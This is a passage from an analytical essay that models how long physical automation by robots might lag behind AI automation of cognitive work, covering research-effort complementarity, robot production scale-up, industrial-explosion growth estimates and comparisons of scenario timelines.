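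Neither approach lets the robot react to a contact that its sensors don't register. Binder's assumption is therefore safest for jobs that a person could do with the same robot by remote control. Holson estimates that people steering today's robots are accurate to only about 1 to 3 centimeters. They can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them, and they feel almost no force. This is enough to fold towels but not to find a loose nut behind a pump.

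### How slow stages limit research effort

The research effort formula in the last section, X = L^(1−f)Z^f, lets a huge amount of software work make up for a shortage of workshop time. A more general version is

X = [(1 − f)L^ρ + fZ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where L is the human labor on each task that people do and Z is the AI labor on each task that AI does. Both start at 1, so X does too. As in Barnett's equation, the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

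If σ is 1, which means ρ approaches zero, this becomes the earlier formula. With half the tasks automated and 100 times as much AI labor,

X = 1^0.5 × 100^0.5 = 10

so research effort rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the tasks are strong complements, ρ is −1 and

X = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/Z)

With L at 1 and Z at 100, X is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. As Z grows without limit, 0.5/Z approaches zero and X approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so unlimited AI labor only doubles research effort.

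Calculating from a timetable gives the same answer. Suppose a new robot hand takes 20 months to develop, ten at the computer and ten in the workshop. If AI eliminates the computer work, the hand still takes ten months, so the team develops hands twice as fast. In the earlier example of robots that must become four times as good, doubling research effort shortens the design lag by about one year if β is 3.1 and by about three years if β is 0.2.

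The doubling assumes that the people who did the computer work don't move to the workshop. If they do, and twice as many people finish the workshop stage in half the time, the hand takes five months and the ceiling is four instead of two. For any automated share f, the ceiling is 1/(1 − f) if people stay where they are and 1/(1 − f)² if they move:

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if people stay | Ceiling if people move |
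|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies the version in which a lab can shift its spending to whatever work is still slow. He also counts the equipment that labs already use, which he assumes is a third of their spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive machines could speed up research at most fourfold if AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and at most 225-fold if it took over 90%. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over about half of those tasks, however intelligent it is. Amodei's country of geniuses would therefore fall short of a tenfold speedup in any field where most of the human work has to happen in a laboratory.

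These ceilings are high partly because Jones assumes that all existing equipment becomes infinitely productive too. If every machine in the lab improved without limit but people kept all their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the work done by equipment, because the other half is done by things like microscopes and buildings, research would go 1.44 times as fast. Robotics labs have plenty of equipment that AI could not improve in this way.

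The strength of the complementarity in robotics is uncertain. Jones uses estimates from his earlier work with Ahmadpoor, which found an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But those estimates come from differences among the people on a project, so they may not apply to AI. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is what one would expect if the other tasks are hard to replace.

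Sometimes researchers find a way around the slow task. *Inference Magazine* gives the example of protein structures. AlphaFold learned to predict them from the results of past experiments, without anyone having to purify each new protein and grow crystals. In 2014, the need for that lab work could reasonably have seemed to prevent AI from automating the discovery of structures. An accurate simulator could similarly replace physical tests of robots. But AlphaFold had a large archive of solved structures to learn from, and robotics has no comparable archive of touch data.

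The ceilings in the table also hold only while f stays the same. If the share of tasks left to people halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the ceiling doubles every year, or quadruples if people move to the remaining tasks. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can keep research accelerating even though some bottleneck always exists. In theory this works for any elasticity, but the human share has to keep shrinking, which is harder in robotics because some of the last tasks need a body.

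### Steps that have to happen in order

Even full automation wouldn't remove every limit. The fourfold ceiling assumed that doubling the number of people would halve the time needed for the workshop stage. This is plausible for assembling robot hands, but not for waiting to see whether they wear out. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that growth models have left out such limits.

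Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. The standard research equation has no such limit. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods, so if the present staff would take a year and λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could finish in ten minutes.

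To fix this, Trammell makes effective research effort depend on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and putting the results together:

effective effort = min(X, P)

Here P is the most effort that current tools can put to use. A good factory simulator raises P because it lets engineers test many changes at once. AIs doing research should also raise P because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in P.

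Progress then depends on how fast P improves. If P keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. A rising share of automated tasks doesn't determine which case applies, because the limit remains even when AI does every task.

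In robotics, P probably depends on the number of test robots as well as on software. Suppose a new hand normally takes five rounds of building and testing, at six weeks a round. Many AI researchers with enough workshops could try a hundred designs in each round instead of one, and might need only two rounds. That would cut the time from 30 weeks to 12. Adding more researchers couldn't cut it below six weeks, the length of one round, unless they found a faster way to build and test.

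Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to divide the work, but he says almost nobody has studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. A fleet like ENPIRE's would suit a robotics version of this experiment, because experimenters could vary the number of agents and robots separately. If doubling the agents sped up progress about as much as doubling the robots, thinking would still be scarce. If only the extra robots helped, much of the design lag would depend on how quickly factories could supply robots.

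## How long does it take to build enough robots?

A finished robot design doesn't replace any workers until factories have built robots from it. If factories make Q robots in the first year and double their output every year, they have made Q(2^T − 1) robots after T years. Setting that total equal to the required fleet, N, gives the production lag:

T = log₂(1 + N/Q)

Building a fleet of 100 million robots takes 13.3 years if factories make 10,000 in the first year, and 6.7 years if they make one million. Doubling the fleet to 200 million adds only about a year, so a forecaster doesn't need to know exactly how many robots are enough.

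The doubling time matters more. If output grows by a factor of a each year, the formula becomes

T = logₐ(1 + (a − 1)N/Q)

where a is 4 if output doubles every six months and 1.41 if it doubles every two years. For a fleet of 100 million:

| Output in the first year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.4 years | 13.3 years | 24.0 years |
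| 50,000 | 6.3 years | 11.0 years | 19.4 years |
| 1 million | 4.1 years | 6.7 years | 10.8 years |

The formula ignores robots that wear out, which makes little difference while output is growing fast. If each robot lasts three years and output doubles annually, only about an eighth of all the robots ever built have worn out, and replacing them adds about ten weeks to the build-up. Wear matters more once growth stops, because keeping 100 million of these robots in service takes about 33 million new ones a year.

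### Output and prices in 2026

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoid robots are being made. For 2025, Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipments, while Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts production above 20,000. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three totals: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The highest is 57% above the lowest, but if output doubles every year, it grows by that much in only eight months.

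In the latest count, the research firm Counterpoint found that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, or about 64,000 a year, according to ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If output doubled annually from that rate, makers would need 10.6 years to build 100 million. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will roughly double each year and pass 510,000 in 2030.

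Few of these robots replace workers. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60% of shipments were for entertainment, research or recording training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%. Tesla, which wants to build robots for factory work, had not started production on its dedicated lines by July. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Elon Musk called Tesla's robot, Optimus, "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made."

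The price of a humanoid robot has fallen to about that of a car. Binder gives $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and a reported target of $20,000 for the full-size Optimus. AgiBot, the largest maker, probably charges less than $31,000 on average. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at nearly $300 million, on 9,700 humanoids, and some of it presumably came from other products. These robots can do only a little useful work, and one with durable hands and a sense of touch might cost much more.

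### What if demand jumped overnight?

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and ask how many the world could be making per year by the end of 2030. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

Humanoid robot output has been doubling every six months, but the forecast doesn't rely on this trend because it started from a few hundred units and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The forecast assumes that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months, which brings output to roughly 200,000 robots a year when demand jumps.

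To estimate how much a jump in demand speeds up growth, they looked at wars:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1-fold | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
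| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1-fold | 1.7-fold |

In the cases they consider most comparable, yearly growth rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5-fold a year, so with the same boost, humanoid production would grow 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, it would rise from 200,000 a year to between 9 and 34 million, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

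It isn't clear whether wars make a good comparison. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks, so investors might spend more. But a wartime government can order a car company to make tanks, while investors in robots would have to outbid car buyers.

Denain and Rivière also estimate the limits directly, starting with factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a humanoid factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would require 40,000 people, and running them would require 40,000 to 120,000.

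The floor space estimate is rough. It is based on a plant where the robot maker Agility hopes to make 10,000 robots a year, which Denain and Rivière lowered to 6,000 to be cautious. The plant now makes 150 to 500 a year. Still, at 6,000 it would make about as many robots per square foot as car factories make cars.

The supply of parts also limits production. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study uses six, so current output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went into them. Suppliers could make more, because reducers don't require clean rooms or the tiny tolerances of computer chips. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand, enough for 5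 to 15 million humanoids a year. But other parts would run short soon after reducers. Current supplies include enough torque sensors for about 1.25 million humanoids and enough roller screws for 1.5 million, though both figures are probably too low because the public data are poor.

The study assumes that robots will have simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorized joints per hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers. A forecaster who agrees with Brooks that manual work requires much better hands should therefore expect robots to take longer to produce as well as to design.

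Combining the limits gives these yearly rates for the end of 2030:

| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | no figure given |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than those from the wartime comparison because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. Drone production can grow sooner, since small workshops can assemble drones. Production of wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, starts from 33 million a year and could also reach the hundreds of millions.

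Robotic arms matter more for factory work, and manufacturers made about 570,000 of them in 2025. Denain and Rivière think a jump in demand could cut the doubling time for established types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. At that pace, manufacturers would be making roughly 3 to 8 million arms a year by the end of 2030.

If manufacturers build 10 million humanoids in 2031 and double output every year, the formula gives a fleet of 100 million in mid-2034, six and a half years after the jump in demand. If they build only 2 million in 2031, the fleet reaches that size in late 2036, almost nine years after the jump. Both delays are shorter than the 10 to 20 years that Lee allows between a prototype and a mass fleet, but they assume a design good enough to create nearly unlimited demand already exists when demand jumps.

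### How fast can machines build more machines?

Once robots can make robots and factories without people, growth depends on how long robots, machines and buildings take to produce an equivalent set of new ones.

Forethought estimates how quickly the number of robots could grow in two ways. The first compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures in billions, which doesn't change the ratio). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Forethought then guesses that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, and concludes that robots could double in number in about a year or less.

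The second way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. For the number of robots to double every year, makers would have to build new factories much faster than that. For this reason, Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

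Neither estimate is strong evidence for one year rather than two. The first starts at two years and is reduced to one by a guess about management. The second depends on several adjustments, and Forethought gives it less weight. Forethought calls the note rough. Each method gives about a year, but the appendix ends with a prediction that initial doubling times will be "on the order of a few years". The number of industrial robots most recently took six years to double, so even a three-year doubling time would be a large acceleration.

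Binder makes a more careful version of the first estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). With only one industry, the fastest possible growth rate would be

g = (1 − m − dk)/k

where m is the material used up per dollar of output, k is the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, and d is the fraction of them that wears out each year. For example, if a dollar of output takes 30 cents of materials and a dollar of equipment that loses a tenth of its value each year, g is 0.6. The industry then doubles every 1.2 years if it reinvests everything.

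Binder does this for 398 industries at once, using government tables of what they buy from one another. He finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the fastest rate, assuming robots and AI replace every worker and production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

With plants running around the clock apart from realistic downtime, each added cost slows growth:

| Assumptions, each added to the last | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
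|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

If plants keep today's hours, the last two doubling times rise to about 18 and 36 months.

Binder's table in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* shows that making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, assuming today's operating hours and excluding the costs added in later rows. This is a larger effect than he suggests in his August article, which says a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth. Growth would still be very fast, but a build-out that needs several doublings would take years longer.

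Binder's and Forethought's results are also not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method, and both results rely on US government data about factories and their equipment. Their agreement supports the calculation more than it supports the assumption that robots can do all the work. The note introducing Forethought's podcast interview with Binder similarly objects that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

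Different production methods could make growth faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder removes offices, driver's cabs and other things that factories need only because people work there. He also allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and older methods that used more labor and less machinery. These changes reduce his central estimate of the doubling time to four to eight months, before allowing for consumption. He is most confident about removing the offices. He is less sure about the older methods, because he has to compare goods made in 1947 with goods made in 2017.

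### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy can't grow at these rates immediately because it makes too little of the machinery and metal needed to build factories. Machinery is 1.1% of US output but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to almost 7%.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition. In a simple version, the existing economy invests a fraction s of its yearly output in a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If each dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

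t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g

years. Binder finds that investing 13% of output, roughly what the US now spends on physical capital, doubles the economy in about five years. Investing only 0.1% still doubles it in about twelve. A reluctant start therefore costs several years but doesn't prevent the growth.

His main model divides the economy into 71 industries. A hypothetical planner shifts investment among them to maximize growth while keeping consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy takes much longer because the industry is already large and power plants are expensive. If plants keep today's hours, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 1.9 years later. If they run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, or about four years with construction time included.

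In Binder's estimate, with plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. If the number doubled once a year from 20 million, it would reach 100 million a little after the sixth year. This is close to the six and a half years in Denain and Rivière's plausible case, even though Binder starts from the whole economy and they start from gearboxes and factories.

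Binder's forecast and Denain and Rivière's are close partly by luck. Binder assumes a planner who wastes nothing and starts on the first day, while real investors might wait to see whether the robots work. His robot figures also leave out the delay before the first factories open. Both choices make his forecast faster. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which makes their forecast slower, and this omission would matter more each year.

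### What could shorten the production lag?

Companies can shorten the production lag by expanding output before the design is ready. Each doubling of output before then takes one doubling time off the lag. If output followed IDC's forecast to 2030 and kept growing at the same rate, factories would be making about 1.9 million humanoids a year in 2032. If output then doubled every year, building a fleet of 100 million would take 5.7 years, compared with 10.6 years if the doubling started from the present rate of production.

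Investors are already paying for some of this. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) covers the stock market listing of Unitree, which shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. The company's profit rose to 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times, so it can spend earnings as well as investors' money on factories. But early capacity helps only if the same factories and suppliers can make the later design. A production line for small robots that dance at theme parks may be of little use for making robots that lift sheets of plywood.

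Robots also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, cost falls by a steady percentage each time production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a cost of $100,000 per robot at 10,000 robots a year and assumes that each doubling cuts it by 20%. A thousandfold increase in output would then bring the cost down to about $11,000. Todd gives 5% to 40% as the range across industries. At 5%, a robot would still cost $60,000, and at 40% it would cost about $600, which is probably less than the cost of its materials.

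Forethought uses experience curves to argue that growth in the number of robots would accelerate, because machines that cost half as much to make can reproduce twice as fast. From data on other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings (a 128-fold increase) would take seven years at a constant growth rate. They would take 4.8 years if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings of the fleet, 3.9 years if it doubles after every three, and 2.0 years if it doubles after each one.

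The fastest case rests on a figure for robots from the investment firm ARK, which doesn't publish its raw data. Forethought also warns that factories, machines and infrastructure may get cheaper more slowly than robots. This is a serious problem for the argument, because robots are a small part of what has to grow. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, making robots is only 1.4% of output, and even free robots and free computing would only shorten the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.1 years at today's hours. Forethought's acceleration would require steel mills and power plants to become cheaper too. The world has already built many of them, so doubling the total ever built, and learning from it, takes longer.

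AI could also raise output before capable robots exist by directing human workers. Forethought guesses that this could increase output tenfold. The estimate includes a factor of two for better workers, based on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. It also includes a factor of three for better-run firms, based on studies in which firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.

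Binder uses a much smaller gain from better-run plants than Forethought's factor of three. A manufacturing plant in the top tenth produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he attributes only about a third of such differences to factors AI could change, such as management and worker education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. Closing a third of a 50% gap raises output by about 17%. Using this figure instead of Forethought's cuts the total from about tenfold to a little under fivefold.

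Either gain could shorten the production lag. If factories would otherwise make a million robots in the first year, a tenfold increase would let them reach 100 million 3.2 years sooner, and a fivefold increase 2.3 years sooner. This assumes that the increase extends to every supplier. Well-directed workers could assemble robots faster, but if the machines that grind reducer gears already run all day, the workers would have to build more grinding machines first.

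### What more money can't easily buy

Construction time is the clearest limit. Suppose machines could grow at a rate r if every new factory opened as soon as investors paid for it, but factories actually open after a delay of τ years. In the simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, the actual growth rate, g, satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

Better machines help less when construction is slow. Doubling r from 0.8 to 1.6 raises g from 0.59 to 0.98 if the delay is six months, but only from 0.38 to 0.54 if the delay is two years.

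Paying for night shifts and prefabricated parts can shorten the delay, but furnace linings still have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to reduce its share of defective chips. Binder accepts these minimum times, but his fastest scenarios assume that AI eliminates all regulatory delay, which intelligence alone can't do.

The supply of machines that make other machines also limits how fast robots can be built. In Binder's transition model, raising the share of output that people save and invest speeds up growth until that share reaches about 70%. Raising it further has almost no effect because the industries that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as they can.

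Todd's proposal to convert car factories has the same problem. Todd calculates that the world makes 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, half of which would equal the weight of over 800 million 80-kilogram robots. Weight is a poor guide, though, because a car contains plenty of steel but very few of the precision reducers that robots need. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that output could grow about tenfold a year at first, as combat aircraft production may have done early in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière's wartime figures are much lower, at 2.8-fold a year for US fighters.

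Computer chips might also run short. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that spending more might not speed up advanced chipmaking, because the industry is so complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so investors could make up for long delays by building more chip factories. He said that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide a shortage. His estimates also assume that an AI worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, chips would slow growth a lot.

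Robots also have to work reliably before factories will buy them by the million. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that a factory running at 99% reliability loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many customers therefore want 99.99%, which allows about three minutes of downtime a month. Agility has reached that level in some specific applications but not with a robot that does many different jobs. Humanoids must also meet the safety requirements that already apply to industrial machines. A manufacturer with unlimited money could build a million robots while waiting for test results and approval, but would have to repair or scrap many of them if the tests found a dangerous fault.

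## How much does the choice of structure change the lag?

Working one example through every structure shows how much the choice changes the lag. Suppose cognitive automation arrives at the start of 2032, and robots must then become four times as good to do essentially all manual work. If they keep improving by 20% a year without help from AI, the design lag is 6.9 years. Factories then make a million robots in the first year and double their output every year, so building a fleet of 100 million takes another 6.7 years. If output doesn't grow until the design is ready, the total lag is 13.6 years, and the fleet is complete in 2045.

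Every number derived from this case is illustrative. The case uses a β of 3.1, the estimate for the whole economy, and a λ of 1.

To compare the structures fairly, each should start from the same 13.6-year lag. The fixed-lag model sets L to that number. A compute threshold can replace only the design stage, because it doesn't cover factories. If effective compute grows at a rate of 0.9 a year, as in one of the *GATE* calculations, a design lag of 6.9 years implies that physical tasks need about 510 times as much effective compute as cognitive tasks. Spacing *GATE*'s tasks evenly gives a similar ratio of 440.

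### A hundred times as much AI research

We now assume 100 times as much AI research labor, which isn't extreme by the standards of people who expect AI to automate research. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that once AIs matter more to AI research than people do, the field will effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

The fixed lag stays at 13.6 years, but in the research-driven model the lag depends on how much of robotics research AI can do. If AI can do every task, research effort rises a hundredfold and the design lag falls to 0.9 years. If it can do half the tasks and they substitute moderately well for the rest (σ = 1), effort rises tenfold. If those tasks are strong complements to the rest (σ = 0.5), effort at most doubles.

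In the compute-threshold model, the extra researchers work on AI algorithms, because the model has no robotics research for them to do. Aschenbrenner guesses that a million times more effort would make algorithmic progress ten times faster, which implies that a hundred times more effort would make it about 2.2 times faster. Software efficiency would then grow at a rate of 1.5 a year instead of 0.7. Chips would accumulate at the same pace, so effective compute would grow at 1.7 a year instead of 0.9.

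| Structure | Design lag | Whole lag, with production afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All structures, before the extra research | 6.9 years | 13.6 years |
| Fixed lag | not separate | 13.6 years |
| Compute threshold | 3.7 years | 10.3 years |
| Research-driven, effort doubles | 5.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Research-driven, effort rises tenfold | 3.4 years | 10.1 years |
| Research-driven, effort rises a hundredfold | 0.9 years | 7.5 years |

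The research-driven results range from 7.5 to 12.5 years, so two forecasters who agree on the structure can still differ by five years. The pessimist's result is closer to the fixed lag than to the optimist's result. Replacing the β of 3.1 with the value for chips, 0.2, would reduce the three research-driven lags to 10.4, 7.4 and 6.7 years.

The compute-threshold result is just as sensitive to k. With the ratio of 10 million that Bara used, the whole lag would be 24.6 years without the extra research and 16.1 years with it. The extra research saves more years when k is high, but the lag is still longer than the fixed lag.

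### What happens when design and production overlap

So far, we have assumed that factories wait for a finished design. At the other extreme, they start production on the first day, and design improvements reach robots that have already left the factory. This is plausible if most improvements are to software. Design and production then happen at the same time, so the lag is the length of whichever takes longer.

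Without AI research, the lag is 6.9 years, because design takes slightly longer than production. With a hundred times as much AI research, the lag is still 6.7 years, because the factories need that long to build the fleet.

Faster factories don't help much on their own either. If they start at the same rate but double output every six months, they make 1.5 million robots in the first year, and the production lag falls to 3.8 years. But the lag remains 6.9 years if nobody speeds up the research. The six-month doubling time is within the four to eight months that *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives for an economy that reinvests everything, and it is in line with what Denain and Rivière infer for humanoids from wartime production.

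| Increase in research effort | In sequence | Overlapping | Overlapping, output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Twofold | 12.5 years | 6.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Tenfold | 10.1 years | 6.7 years | 3.8 years |
| A hundredfold | 7.5 years | 6.7 years | 3.8 years |

With overlapping stages, better research and faster factories shorten the lag much more together than separately. The last column also shows that once research effort has risen tenfold, design takes less time than production, so another tenfold increase doesn't shorten the lag any further.

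Complete overlap is optimistic, because some early robots will have hands or joints that software can't fix. In a more cautious version, factories expand from the first day but scrap every robot they make before the design is finished. If the design takes D years, the lag is log₂(2^D + 100). This gives 7.8 years without AI research and 6.7 with a hundredfold increase, so the research saves a little over a year. Most of the benefit of overlap therefore comes from having large factories ready when the design is finished, and less from the early robots.

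Cotra's estimate of the lag is shorter than any in the table. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* reports that she expects AI to be better than the top human experts at any remote task in the early 2030s. She thinks AIs could run chip factories, repair equipment and gather raw materials without human labor within one or two years after that.

Part of the difference is the number of robots needed. If factories made a million robots in the first year and doubled their output annually, they would have made three million after two years. If each did the work of six people, as Forethought assumes for a robot that works day and night, they would replace 18 million workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, so three million very good robots might be nearly enough for the event she has in mind, but far too few to do essentially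 all manual work. Her estimate also assumes that the design is finished almost immediately, which happens in this case only if AI can do nearly all the research.

### Starting three years earlier

Suppose instead that cognitive automation comes in 2029. With a fixed lag of 13.6 years, physical automation also comes three years earlier, in 2042.

If production determines the lag and robot output was already doubling every year, AI arriving in 2029 instead of 2032 may not change when the fleet reaches 100 million. Output of a million robots a year in 2032 implies only 125,000 a year in 2029. Building 100 million from that lower start takes 9.6 years instead of 6.7, so the fleet reaches its target in August 2038 either way. The lag grows by three years, as it does when robots follow a separate trend, because AI's earlier arrival doesn't speed up the growth of robot production.

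AI brings the robot fleet forward only to the extent that it speeds up growth in robot output. If output doubled every two years before cognitive automation and every year after it, automating cognitive work three years earlier would lengthen the lag by a year and a half, so the fleet would arrive only a year and a half earlier.

The same reasoning applies to design. Robots in 2029 are three years less advanced, so they have to become 7.3 times as good instead of four times. With a hundredfold increase in research effort, this takes 2.8 years instead of 0.9, and the design is finished 1.1 years earlier. With a tenfold increase, it is finished only two months earlier.

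The gain is so small because a β of 3.1 implies that human research effort was growing very fast. In 2029 it would be about a sixth of its 2032 level, so AI would multiply a much smaller effort. With a β of 0.2, effort grows slowly, and a tenfold boost would bring a design forward by more than two years.

A compute-threshold model gives three different answers, depending on why cognitive automation came early.

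- If effective compute grew faster than expected, the lag shrinks too. Suppose the cognitive threshold was six years away and growth doubles. AI reaches that threshold in three years, and the design lag falls from 6.9 years to 3.5. Capable robots arrive about six and a half years earlier.
- If both kinds of work need less computing power than expected, k stays the same. The lag doesn't change, and the robots come three years earlier.
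- If only cognitive work needs less, the physical threshold stays where it was. The robots arrive on the original date, after a lag that is three years longer.

When AI is ahead of schedule, how a forecaster should revise the robotics forecast depends on the reason. Evidence that chips or algorithms are improving faster than expected should shorten the lag. But evidence that office work is easier to automate than it looked should lengthen it, unless there is reason to think that physical work such as plumbing is easier to automate too.

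### Does faster AI progress come with a shorter lag?

People often expect a derived lag to be short in worlds where AI progress is fast and long where it is slow. Davidson's published results fit this pattern within cognitive work. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he tries lowering his median estimate of the training compute needed for full cognitive automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹. He would then put about 70% on AI going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years. The lower requirement brings cognitive automation closer and makes the transition to it what he describes as significantly faster.

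*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces a simulation of how AI automates AI research, reports that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with updated data his model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. Adding a fixed lag to the new date would put physical automation about a decade sooner than before. Using a compute threshold for robots would bring it forward further, because faster growth also shortens the lag after cognitive automation.

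The same correlation widens the range of dates. For example, cognitive automation could come in 2029, 2032 or 2035, with AI multiplying robotics research by 100, 10 or 2 respectively. Design and production happen in sequence in all three scenarios. With a fixed lag of 10.1 years, physical automation comes between 2039 and 2045, a range of six years. If the lag instead depends on the amount of research, the range is eleven years, assuming robots and factories are equally advanced in each scenario when cognitive automation arrives.

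That last condition matters a great deal. If robots and factories instead improve on their own schedule until AI arrives, the correlation reverses:

| Cognitive automation | Increase in research effort | Lag and date if robotics starts from the same level | Lag and date if robotics improves on its own schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | A hundredfold | 7.5 years (2036) | 12.5 years (2041) |
| 2032 | Tenfold | 10.1 years (2042) | 10.1 years (2042) |
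| 2035 | Twofold | 12.5 years (2047) | 6.7 years (2041) |

In the last column, robots improve by 20% a year and factory output doubles every year until cognitive automation. The early scenario has much better AI but three years less progress in robotics, while the late one has weak AI and high factory output. The dates for physical automation in the three scenarios fall within about seven months of one another. A research-driven model can therefore produce a longer lag when AI progress is fast, even though AI research always helps robotics.

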